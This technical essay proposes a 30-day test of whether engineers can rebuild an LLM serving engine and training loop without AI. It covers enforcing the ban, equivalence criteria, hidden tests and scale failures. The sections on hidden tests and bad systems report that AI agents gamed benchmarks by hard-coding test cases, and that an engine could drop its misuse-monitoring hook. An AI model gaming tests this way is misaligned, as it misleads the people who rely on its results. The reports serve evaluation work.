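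Organisers could avoid most of these problems by using only archives from before generative AI. For code, Horikawa and colleagues date the end of that era to 29 June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its code completion tool. But this cutoff excludes much human work, including the 2023 paper that introduced PagedAttention. Compilers from 2021 also lack support for many newer chips, so the team might need old hardware.

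The end of 2024 is a more practical cutoff. The earliest agent-written pull request in the dataset that Horikawa and colleagues used dates from 24 December 2024, and AI still wrote only a tiny share of Anthropic's code then. A snapshot from that time would contain some AI-completed lines and some text that people wrote with ChatGPT, but very little work by agents. Documents are harder to check than code because people paste text between programs without leaving a record of its source. An independently dated copy is about the best evidence available for a document.

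### METR's trial and its redesign

METR's trial is useful evidence about what happens when organisers ask developers to give up AI, although METR ran it to measure how much AI speeds them up (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

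In a study of developers using AI tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown is no guide to how today's agents affect speed. The developers' misjudgment matters more here, because it suggests a company can't find out how well its staff would manage without AI just by asking them.

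To check compliance, Becker and colleagues had developers record their screens, and reviewers labelled 143 hours of video, or 29% of all the time worked. The reviewers found AI use in three of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where METR had forbidden it, and at least one of the three was apparently accidental. Some developers reduced the risk of accidents by keeping a separate editor for those tasks. METR also dropped one developer for widespread cheating and excluded their work from the results. The true rate of forbidden AI use was probably somewhat higher, because reviewers labelled the shorter recordings first and a screen recording wouldn't show AI use on a phone.

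METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and pay of $50 an hour. The estimates shifted towards a speedup, with tasks taking 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both ranges of uncertainty included zero. METR (2026) considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay probably contributed to this reluctance as well.

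METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. A rebuild test already has a fixed task, so participants can't hold back tasks they dread. But they have to give up AI for 30 days, while METR's developers gave it up for only a couple of hours at a time. If the company asks for volunteers, it will tend to get the engineers who depend on AI least, and their result will overstate how capable the rest of the staff are. A company can assign employees instead, which METR couldn't do with open-source developers, but it should still report how many asked to be excused.

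### Enforcing the ban

A network isolated from the internet blocks every AI service that runs outside it. It also blocks online manuals and software downloads, so the organisers have to copy these in beforehand. Choosing what to copy gives them a convenient way to apply the document ban.

Isolation does not stop anyone from running a model locally. A capable open-weight model fits on a portable drive, and a team rebuilding a serving engine has the GPUs to run it. The organisers should therefore supply clean machines and control which files come in. However, they can't exclude the model that the team has to serve. If the team gets it working on day 20, it will have an AI assistant for the last ten days. A one-billion-parameter model writes code poorly, but with a larger model the loophole would be serious. The simplest remedy is to let the team run only a fixed set of test prompts and to log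 every prompt.

Screen recording can catch AI use that isolation misses, but somebody has to watch the recordings. Four people working for 30 days would produce 120 days of video. Suppose team members used AI on seven of those days, or about 6%, close to the share of recordings in which METR's reviewers saw it. Reviewers would have to watch 33 days, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of including at least one of the seven. Automatic logs of running programs and GPU use take less time to review and might reveal a local model sooner.

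Colleagues outside the test are a less obvious source of AI help. An engineer can ask a friend how to manage a key-value cache, and the friend can ask Claude and pass on the answer without mentioning it. A ban on all contact would prevent this, but it would also remove the help from colleagues that engineers would rely on most in a real outage. It would be better to name a few colleagues who agree to answer without AI, and to log their conversations with the team. Bodkin et al. face a similar choice in their comprehension audits, and let people use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it. That exception would be risky in a rebuild test, where finding the right piece of code can be much of the job.

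No rule can remove what people have already learned from AI, so the organisers can only stop participants from bringing notes. An engineer who spent last year asking Claude about GPU memory will still have that knowledge during the test, as they would in a real outage.

### A rule for the example test

The example test bans AI-written documents and allows only tools from before 2025. A company concerned only with AI outages would allow AI-written documents and current tools. The rule could read as follows.

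For 30 days, team members do not use generative AI for the test on any device. This includes chat assistants, coding agents, code completion that uses a language model, and AI summaries in search results. They may use completion that only looks up names already in the code. People write the specification without AI. The team may also read an offline library of manuals and papers for which the organisers hold a copy dated before 1 January 2025. Logs of past requests contain the model's own answers, so the organisers remove any that concern programming. The organisers supply versions of PyTorch, compilers and kernel libraries released before 1 January 2025, and chips that those versions support, but do not certify that people wrote every line of the software. The team works only on the supplied machines, on an isolated network, and brings in no files or notes. It may run the supplied model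 only on the organisers' test prompts. The organisers record screens, log GPU use and review a random quarter of the recordings. Two named colleagues may answer questions without using AI, and the organisers log every exchange. Anyone who uses AI by accident reports it the same day, and the team deletes whatever came of it. If anyone uses AI deliberately or hides an accident, the organisers publish the result but do not call it unassisted.

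## Deciding whether the rebuilt system matches the original

A team that keeps to the ban for 30 days still has to show that its engine and training loop match the old ones. The test should not require identical code, because very different programs can do the same job. ProgramBench is a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the first model to pass one of its tasks completely, did so in C at one setting and in Python at another, according to Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's developers.

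Identical weights are also the wrong standard, because the old training loop probably couldn't reproduce its own weights. A training run starts from random weights and takes its data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Using the same seed may not be enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that a common kernel for the attention step in training adds numbers in whatever order the chip's cores finish. The order affects the rounding, and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. Another version of the kernel avoids this but needs 40% more arithmetic.

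Organisers can compare the original and rebuilt systems on function, performance and outcome. The systems match in function if they give the same output for the same input, within a tolerance. They match in performance if they are about as fast and use about as much memory. They match in outcome if their results are equally good, as when two training loops produce different weights but equally accurate models. Function and performance matter most for a serving engine, while outcome and performance matter most for a training loop.

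### Why one prompt can get many answers

A serving engine can give different answers to the same prompt even when organisers switch off random sampling so that it always picks the highest-scoring token. A test that required the old and new engines to produce identical text would therefore usually fail even an unchanged engine. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with random sampling off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time.

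The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The kernels that generate text normally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on when GPU cores finish, though many engineers had assumed it did. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

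The number of requests that the engine processes together does vary. A kernel may split its sums one way for a batch of five requests and another way for a batch of fifty, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one the engine picks, and every later token depends on that choice. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem.

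Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 26 seconds on vLLM and 42 seconds with the better version of the kernels. A rebuild team could use such kernels for debugging, since any remaining variation would point to a bug. They wouldn't make the new engine match the old one exactly, because each engine could add in a different fixed order.

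More precise arithmetic also reduces the noise. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, store weights in 16 bits but do all calculations in 32. Organisers could score both engines this way, but they would then have to check the ordinary 16-bit kernels separately.

### Criteria for the serving engine

It is better to compare the probabilities that the engines assign to each possible next token. The organisers give both engines the same passages and record the probabilities at every position. Because both engines read the same text throughout, a near-tie at one position can't change the rest of the comparison. At each position, the difference is

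D = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where p(x) is the old engine's probability for token x, q(x) is the new engine's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two agree exactly. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the organisers first compare the old engine with itself at different batch sizes.

The average of D might barely change if a rebuilt engine had a rare fault, such as Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, which affected only some requests. The organisers should therefore also set a limit for the positions with the largest differences. They should check the sampler separately by giving it a fixed set of scores, having it draw 100,000 tokens, and comparing the token frequencies with the correct ones.

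The right limit depends on what the company uses the engine for, since an engine could be fine for chat but unsuitable for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the serving engine generates attempts and the training loop recalculates their probabilities. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for small differences between the engine's probabilities and the training loop's, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the differences or eliminated them.

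The example test could use the following criteria, with invented limits.

| Criterion | What the organisers measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | D on 2,000 fixed prompts, under light and heavy load | Average and worst 1% no more than twice the old engine's difference from itself |
| Throughput | Tokens per second on replayed requests | At least 80% of the old engine's |
| Latency | Wait for the first token and gaps between later ones, for the slowest 1% of requests | At most 1.5 times the old engine's |
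| Memory | Number of 4,000-token conversations that fit on the chips at once | At least 90% of the old number |
| Overload | Ten minutes of twice the requests that the old engine can handle | No crashes or corrupted answers, and normal latency within a minute afterwards |

If the rebuilt system reaches 80% of the original's throughput, a company could make up the difference with 25% more chips, which is tolerable in an emergency. The organisers should measure throughput and latency in the same run, because larger batches can increase throughput but make each user wait longer. They should also test overload separately, because some code, such as the routine that evicts requests, runs only when memory is full. If that never happens during scoring, an engine with a broken eviction routine could pass every other criterion.

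### Criteria for the training loop

The main criterion for the training loop is the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The organisers calculate it on text that neither model trained on, at several points during the run and at the end, because two loops can reach the same final loss even if one was unstable along the way.

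A similar problem arises in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long computer systems take to train a model to a set quality. In the language-model test that AMD describes, each run shuffles its training data, but every evaluation uses the same 1,024 passages in the same order. According to Dell, MLPerf also checks for submissions whose loss falls faster than the reference system's. In a rebuild test, a loss far below the original could mean that some of the evaluation text had leaked into the training data.

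A quicker check can find many bugs on the first day. The organisers give both loops the same starting weights and batches of data, then compare the losses over the first hundred steps. If the losses differ noticeably at the first step, the new loop calculates the model's predictions or its loss wrongly. If they agree at the first step and differ at the second, the fault is probably in how the new loop adjusts the weights.

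Benchmark scores can reveal faults that hardly affect the loss, such as a mistake in splitting numbers into tokens, but they are noisy. If a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 1.6 percentage points, so a two-point gap between the old and new models is weak evidence of a real difference.

Hardware efficiency is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or six billion per token for the model in the example test. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second that processes 60,000 tokens a second is running at 36%. A training loop that skipped half the calculations would also be very fast, and NVIDIA warns that speed is not enough unless the model reaches the required accuracy.

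The last criterion is recovery from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state from which a run can restart after a crash. The organisers train one model for 2,000 steps without interruption. They stop a second, otherwise identical run at step 1,000, restart it from its checkpoint, and compare the two loss curves. If the team saved the weights but forgot the running averages that many training methods use to size each update, the loss will probably jump after the restart. If the team forgot to save the run's position in the training data, the model will train on some text twice, which is harder to spot because the loss on the repeated text will look better than it should.

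A loop could meet all these criteria and still have faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

### How many training runs to compare

Suppose the final loss varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the organisers will accept a rebuilt loop whose loss is up to 0.010 higher than the original's. A difference of 0.010 means the model gives the correct token a probability about 1% lower on average. The organisers train five models with the old loop and three with the new one, and the new loop's average loss is 0.006 higher. That is within the tolerance, but with so few runs the true difference could still be more than 0.010.

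To allow for luck, the organisers calculate an upper bound on the true difference:

upper bound = d + t × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Here d is the measured difference, s is the standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and gets smaller as the number of runs increases. If the true difference were above a one-sided 95% bound, the team would have had to be unusually lucky to get these results.

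With five old runs and three new ones, t is 1.943, and the bound is 0.006 + 1.943 × 0.004 × 0.730, or about 0.012. This is above the tolerance of 0.010, so the organisers have not shown a match. If they trained ten models with each loop and got the same average difference and spread, t would be 1.734 and the bound would be 0.006 + 1.734 × 0.004 × 0.447, or about 0.009, so they would have shown a match.

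A conventional significance test would be misleading because it checks for any difference, however small. With five runs of one system and three of the other, it shows no significant difference at the 5% level, so a careless organiser could pass the team simply because there were too few runs to detect one. With ten runs of each, it shows a clearly significant difference, even though the organisers now have good evidence that the difference is small enough to accept.

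The number of runs needed depends on how good the new loop is. If it is equivalent to the old one, five runs of one and three of the other will show a match about 90% of the time. If its true loss is 0.006 higher, ten runs of each will show a match only about 70% of the time, and the organisers would need around twenty of each to get above 90%. MLPerf's minimum ranges from three runs for a large language model to 40 for medical image segmentation. An earlier Dell overview attributes the differences between such minimums to how much the results vary, what each run costs, and how likely a run is to reach the target.

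The team should not be able to repeat the comparison until it passes. A loop whose true loss is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The organisers can set the number of scoring attempts in advance, or count every run the team submits.

### Tests that the team can't see

A team that knows exactly how the organisers will score its work may build only what the scoring covers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks with some tests visible and others hidden. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combined features as a real user would. Every leading model did very well on the visible tests but consistently failed hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the test cases. Human engineers are less likely to go that far,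 but under a deadline they could easily tune an engine to the published prompts.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) shows how organisers could make hidden tests from the system they want to replace. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An agent must rebuild each program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent has no internet access and can write the new version in any language.

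To make the tests, another agent reads the original source code, runs the program on many inputs, and records the results as the correct answers. It then checks which lines of code the tests run and writes more tests to reach the rest. For the compression tool zstd, one test compresses a file, changes a single byte, and checks that the program detects the damage. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original doesn't pass every time, and any that a dummy program can pass. They also have the agent rewrite weak tests, such as those that only check whether the program exits without an error, which cut the share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The typical program had 770 tests, and in a sample of 100 programs the tests ran about 80% of the code on average.

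Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program could be far slower than the original and still get full marks. It could also behave differently on any input the tests don't include.

Hidden tests can also be unfair. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and reported no tests of undocumented commands. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, identifies two such commands in seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. If the critique is right, the check missed them. Agents in ProgramBench can at least experiment with the original program, but the team in the example test has no running copy. The organisers should therefore trace every hidden test to a sentence in the specification and drop any they can't trace. If the company distrusts its AI, people should write the tests too.

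The critique also suggests checking whether software that depends on the rebuilt program still works. Anthropic's developers did this when they used a C compiler that Claude had written to compile the Linux kernel. For a serving engine, the organisers could connect the company's chat product and internal tools to the rebuilt version for a day. This might expose some of the conditions that the specification leaves out.

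### Pass, fail and partial credit

Yang and colleagues count a program as resolved only if it passes every test, and as almost resolved if it passes at least 95%. In their original results, none of the nine models resolved any task, and the best almost resolved 3% of tasks. Those scores are out of date, but the gap between strict and lenient scoring persists. On a coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra's best entry has a strict solve rate of 16% and a core solve rate of 69%.

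A pass/fail rule gives the test a definite end. Without one, nobody could say when the team had finished, so the rebuild time could not be measured. But the rule can be too harsh. If a good system has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, it has only about a 60% chance of meeting all ten. Even the original system may not get full marks. Harbor's version of ProgramBench carries a warning that the original programs should score slightly below 100% on average, partly because some tests give inconsistent results. Before the test begins, the organisers should score the original system several times and loosen or remove any criterion that it sometimes fails.

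Partial credit is more informative about teams that don't finish. A team that met nine criteria by day 30 is much further along than one that never got the engine to start. The critique of ProgramBench proposes giving an important test a weight of 100 and an obscure one a weight of 1, and PaperBench, a benchmark of research replication, also has a weighted rubric. But with any weights, strong results in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose a new engine passes 99 of 100 tests but fails the other by sending part of one user's conversation to somebody else. No company should put that engine into service, whatever its total score.

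The example test therefore uses the pass/fail rule to decide when to stop the clock. The organisers also publish a weighted score, mainly for teams that run out of time.

### Passing with a bad system

An engine could meet every criterion in the table and still be unsafe. To save time, the team might load weights from a type of file that can contain hidden programs. It might let users share cached work, which could allow an attacker to guess from response times what other people had asked. Or it might leave out the connection that monitoring software uses to read requests and look for misuse, which could even make the engine faster. The organisers can add requirements to the specification to rule out these problems, but they are unlikely to think of every one.

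Somebody should therefore read the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The organisers could also use an AI judge, since the ban on AI applies only to the team. If the test covers a scenario in which people distrust AI, a security engineer from outside the team would have to review the code without an AI judge.

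Maintainability is harder to measure. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the software company Cognition built its own benchmark because existing ones gave high scores to code that passed tests but would not last in a real codebase. Yang and colleagues found that AI-written programs that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of three files, compared with 15 for the originals. They also had fewer, longer functions. A short program isn't necessarily bad, as nano-vLLM shows, and a human team might organise its code better. But a team with 30 days has little reason to write documentation or tests for future maintainers.

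The organisers could give an engineer from outside the team two days to add a small feature, such as a new sampling rule, without AI or the team's help. If the engineer can't do it, the company will depend on the four people who built the engine for every later change. A company that only wants a stopgap for an outage can skip this check, because it will discard the new engine when the old one comes back.

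## Failures that appear only at large scale

The example test is a small-scale proxy that uses far fewer chips, or a far smaller model, than the real system. In a month on a handful of chips, the team will probably never see a chip fail, and the training data may not contain the unusual case that triggers a rare bug. Settings that work for a small model can fail badly on a large one. Test prompts are also much less varied than the requests of millions of users.

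OpenAI did "a number of very large de-risking runs", trial runs meant to expose problems early, for GPT-4.5, which it released in 2025, according to a talk by the team that Lockwood quotes. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises the same talk, in which the team said that OpenAI almost always starts a big run with many unresolved issues. If experienced engineers need large trials and still expect trouble, a pass on eight chips is weak evidence that a team could run a large cluster.

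### How often chips fail

Suppose each chip interrupts training once every M hours on average. N chips running for T hours then cause about NT/M interruptions, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−NT/M).

If M is 50,000 hours, or almost six years, a run on 16,384 chips stops about every three hours. Its chance of getting through a day without stopping is roughly one in 2,600. A run on eight chips has a 2.7% chance of being interrupted in a week, and an 11% chance over all 30 days of the example test.

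The 50,000-hour figure is realistic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) cites Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs took 54 days, with an interruption every 2.78 hours on average. That is about 466 interruptions, or one per 45,500 GPU-hours. The formula assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at any time, which is only roughly true. OpenAI had many more failures early in the life of new hardware, and ByteDance had more towards the end of its long runs.

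At this rate of interruption, slow recovery wastes a lot of time. Suppose a training loop saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart. Each interruption loses 25 minutes on average, ten to restart and about 15 to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. On 16,384 chips, that is about 14% of the time. A team with eight chips would lose only 25 minutes every 260 days, so it would have no reason to speed up recovery.

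ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time. It copies the training state to other machines' memory and keeps spare machines ready to take over. Reinforcement learning needs additional fault handling because some chips generate answers while others train on them. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that handles failures in generation and training separately and preserves the answers generated so far. In an extreme test with an eight-billion-parameter model, it kept training productive 80% of the time, 20% better than ByteRobust.

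Engineers also have to work out what failed. Wan and colleagues count about 55,000 incidents over three months, across almost 780,000 training jobs of all sizes. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, account for 36% of the incidents. Another 10% are hangs, in which the job stops making progress without reporting an error. The usual communication library may log nothing for 30 or 60 minutes after a hang begins.

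Engineers often can't tell the cause of a failure from its symptom. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance recorded 62 crashes in which a program accessed memory it shouldn't have. The company's own training code caused 41 of them, and faulty hardware or other infrastructure caused 21. Of 26 hangs, the training code caused five and infrastructure caused 21. A rebuild team would find it harder than ByteDance did to identify the cause, since all of its code would be new and it would have no older version to go back to.

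### Chips that calculate wrongly

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong numbers without an error message. It is especially harmful in large training runs because the chips combine their parameter updates at each step, so one wrong value can spread to every copy of the model. The loss may then jump or become NaN (not a number), or it may barely change, since neural networks tolerate many small errors.

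Faulty chips are hard to identify because they calculate correctly most of the time. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of them. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI, where a processor in one machine occasionally miscalculated and caused crashes in the data system that ChatGPT searches. Several weeks of stress testing failed to reproduce the fault, but the crashes stopped when OpenAI took the machine out of service.

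When simpler checks fail, ByteRobust finds the faulty machine by running the same job on small groups of machines, then regrouping them and running it again. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system first makes six groups of consecutive numbers, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. It then groups the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so the system identifies it as the faulty one. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance has found is usually true, and it requires the fault to reappear in both runs. Only 1.23% of failures in the company's largest jobs required this method.

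### Bugs with rare triggers

The GPT-4.5 run had a bug that crashed it only once every hundred or thousand steps. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the talk that a crash this rare was easy to dismiss, but that the team refused to leave it in. The team had several other open bugs with seemingly unrelated symptoms.

Engineers voted on the most likely cause. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *Behind GPT-4.5* that they first suspected OpenAI's own, more complicated kernels. A bug in PyTorch's torch.sum, which adds up a list of numbers, got the fewest votes. It seemed unlikely because so many people use PyTorch for such basic operations. OpenAI mostly ran its own kernels and used PyTorch's only in corner cases where speed didn't matter much.

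The explanation with the fewest votes was correct. Somebody reading the code noticed that OpenAI's run used a path inside the function that most programs never reach. With certain data, that path accessed the wrong memory. When the team fixed it, the other bugs disappeared too.

This story is a problem for the example test because the organisers leave PyTorch in place and treat it as reliable. A short trial would probably miss such a bug. Suppose the trigger occurs once every ten billion tokens. A large run that processes ten million tokens per step would crash about every thousand steps. A trial of 2,000 steps at half a million tokens per step would have a 90% chance of finishing without a crash.

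Bronson gives figures for another bug that depended on scale. The bug had been in GNU libunwind, an open-source library that OpenAI's data system used to recover from errors, for more than 18 years. During each recovery, there were about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds when a signal from the operating system could overwrite an address that the program was about to use. Signals arrived every 10⁻² seconds of processor time, so each recovery had a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a crash. An overloaded machine went through 10,000 recoveries a second and would crash about every three hours. A test machine with one recovery a second would run for about three years between crashes.

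OpenAI's engineers took longer to find it because they mixed up its crashes with those from the faulty processor. Each set of crashes seemed to rule out the correct explanation of the other. They separated the two only after ChatGPT wrote a script to classify a year's worth of crash files. People could have written that script, but a team working without AI would need to allow time for writing such tools as well as for the rebuild.

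### Training that becomes unstable

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, often followed by a recovery. The simplest case has one parameter, x, and a loss of λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When ηλ exceeds 2, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the loss grows. In a real network, the curvature tends to rise during training until updates overshoot in this way. The parameters may then land in a flatter region where training can continue.

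ByteDance's engineers respond to spikes by skipping the batches of data that seem to cause them or by changing settings such as the learning rate. Deciding when to step in takes judgement. The GPT-4.5 team was asked how often a run looked really bad but turned out to be fine, and answered that it was probably about half the time. Engineers who have only trained small models have had little practice at telling which runs need intervention.

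Another kind of instability comes from attention logits, the scores that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier token. The model calculates a score by multiplying a query, a list of numbers for the current token, with a key for the earlier one:

z = q · k / √d,

where d is the length of each list. If two tokens score 2 and 1, they get weights of 73% and 27%. If they score 200 and 100, the first gets practically all the weight. Small changes to the scores then have almost no effect, so training can't easily correct them. Researchers had run into this problem with a 22-billion-parameter image model.

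In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this failure in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. Training failed in every model whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000. From the trend across smaller models, they predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained it, it failed as predicted. The remedy used on the large image model, rescaling the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them, also worked on small models. It let a 1.2-billion-parameter model train at a learning rate of 0.3.

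This is good evidence that small tests can expose some instabilities that normally appear only in large models, if the organisers provoke them. In the example test, the organisers could train with the old and new loops at several learning rates, up to perhaps 30 times the normal one, and compare the rates at which each loop becomes unstable. But the experiments concern slow failures, not sudden spikes, and most of them examine problems that other researchers had already found in large models.

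Wortsman and colleagues also looked for poorly documented problems and found one by comparing models of different sizes. AdamW, a common method for sizing updates, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients (the calculated corrections to the parameters) plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As models grew, the gradients shrank to about the size of that constant, 10⁻⁸, and the updates became too small. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model. A team that trained only one small model could keep the default and see nothing wrong. Training three or four sizes would reveal the trend, and most of the extra models could be smaller than the one in the example test, so they would add little to the cost.

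### Serving faults in real traffic

The three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems in 2025 show how a fault can affect many users while barely changing average test scores. One of them, a routing error, began on 5 August and at first sent only 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers. If the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly but only 60% on the wrong servers, misrouting 0.8% of questions would lower its score by 0.16 percentage points. The standard error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.3 points, so the test could not reliably detect a drop that small.

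On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common. Two days later, when misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the same hypothetical test would have shown a drop of 3.2 points. Users noticed the problem sooner than a drop of that size would suggest, because after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, and some had serious problems while others saw no change.

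The other two bugs were also present by then. The wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. The compiler bug's history went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped from consideration and added a workaround. The apparent cause was that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could give different tokens the highest score.

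In late August, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse bug. To save time, the engine used an approximate method to find the highest-scoring tokens, and with some batch sizes that method returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. They switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

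A rebuild team could easily reintroduce a bug like this, because the specification's writers would probably leave out an old workaround that they thought addressed a different problem.

InfoQ notes that heavy load caused none of the three bugs, so the overload criterion in the example test would not have exposed them. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes two of the company's reasons for the slow diagnosis: its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

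A similar problem arose in 2026, in the Claude Code product rather than the serving engine. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after a user had been away for over an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When they later gave Claude Opus 4.7 all the relevant code, it found the bug, so people working without AI would lose a useful reviewer for this sort of mistake.

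### Tests short of a full-scale run

The organisers can test for some of these failures without paying for a full-scale run. The table shows what each method can reach.

| Method | Hardware failures | Rare software bugs | Unstable training | Serving faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying logs | None | Bugs that recorded data triggers | Spikes that follow particular batches | Faults that depend on the content or timing of requests |
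| Simulating a cluster | Mistakes in detection and restarting | Some bugs in coordination | None | Some routing errors |
| Injecting faults | Failures that the organisers think of | How well the system recovers from a crash | How well the team responds | Failed servers and wrong settings |
| Borrowing the real cluster | Common failures | Bugs that occur every few hours | Problems near the chosen checkpoint | Faults in the real fleet, if live requests reach the new engine |

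Replaying logs is the cheapest method, and it works best if the organisers keep the original timing. If they squeezed a day of requests into an hour, no user would be away for more than a few minutes, and the Claude Code bug of 2026 would never appear. Privacy rules may prevent them from using the most informative conversations. For training, they can replay the batches that came just before a crash or spike in the old run. Public records of large runs, such as the logbook for Meta's OPT-175B model, can help them choose realistic problems.

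A simulated cluster replaces most of the chips with programs that exchange the same control messages but don't do the calculations. It can test whether the rebuilt software starts thousands of processes in the right order, notices that one has stopped, and assigns its work to another. It can't reveal a chip that calculates wrongly or a model that becomes unstable, and the failures it simulates are only as realistic as its designers make them.

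Fault injection can use real chips. Wan and colleagues removed up to four machines at a time from a cluster of 1,024, and then 32 at once to imitate a failed network switch. In the example test, the organisers could stop one process, make another hang, and change a few numbers in one chip's updates to imitate silent corruption. They would then measure how long the team takes to notice and recover. Companies already run such exercises, called game days, on working systems. Nobody would have thought to inject the torch.sum bug, so good results here are evidence only of recovery from familiar faults.

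The organisers may not need the whole cluster to test communication between chips. ByteDance trained a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs by running 128 copies, each spread over 128 GPUs. Two copies would need only 256 GPUs but still use every kind of communication in the full run, both within a copy and between copies. ByteRobust's group tests rely on the same idea. A 256-GPU test would be much larger than one on eight chips, but it could still miss a delay or memory problem that grows with the number of copies.

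At the failure rate used above, borrowing the full cluster for six hours would give an 86% chance of at least one real interruption. It would take about 98,000 chip-hours, 17 times what eight chips use in 30 days. The organisers should start from a late checkpoint of an old run, because the beginning of training would reveal little about problems that develop after weeks.

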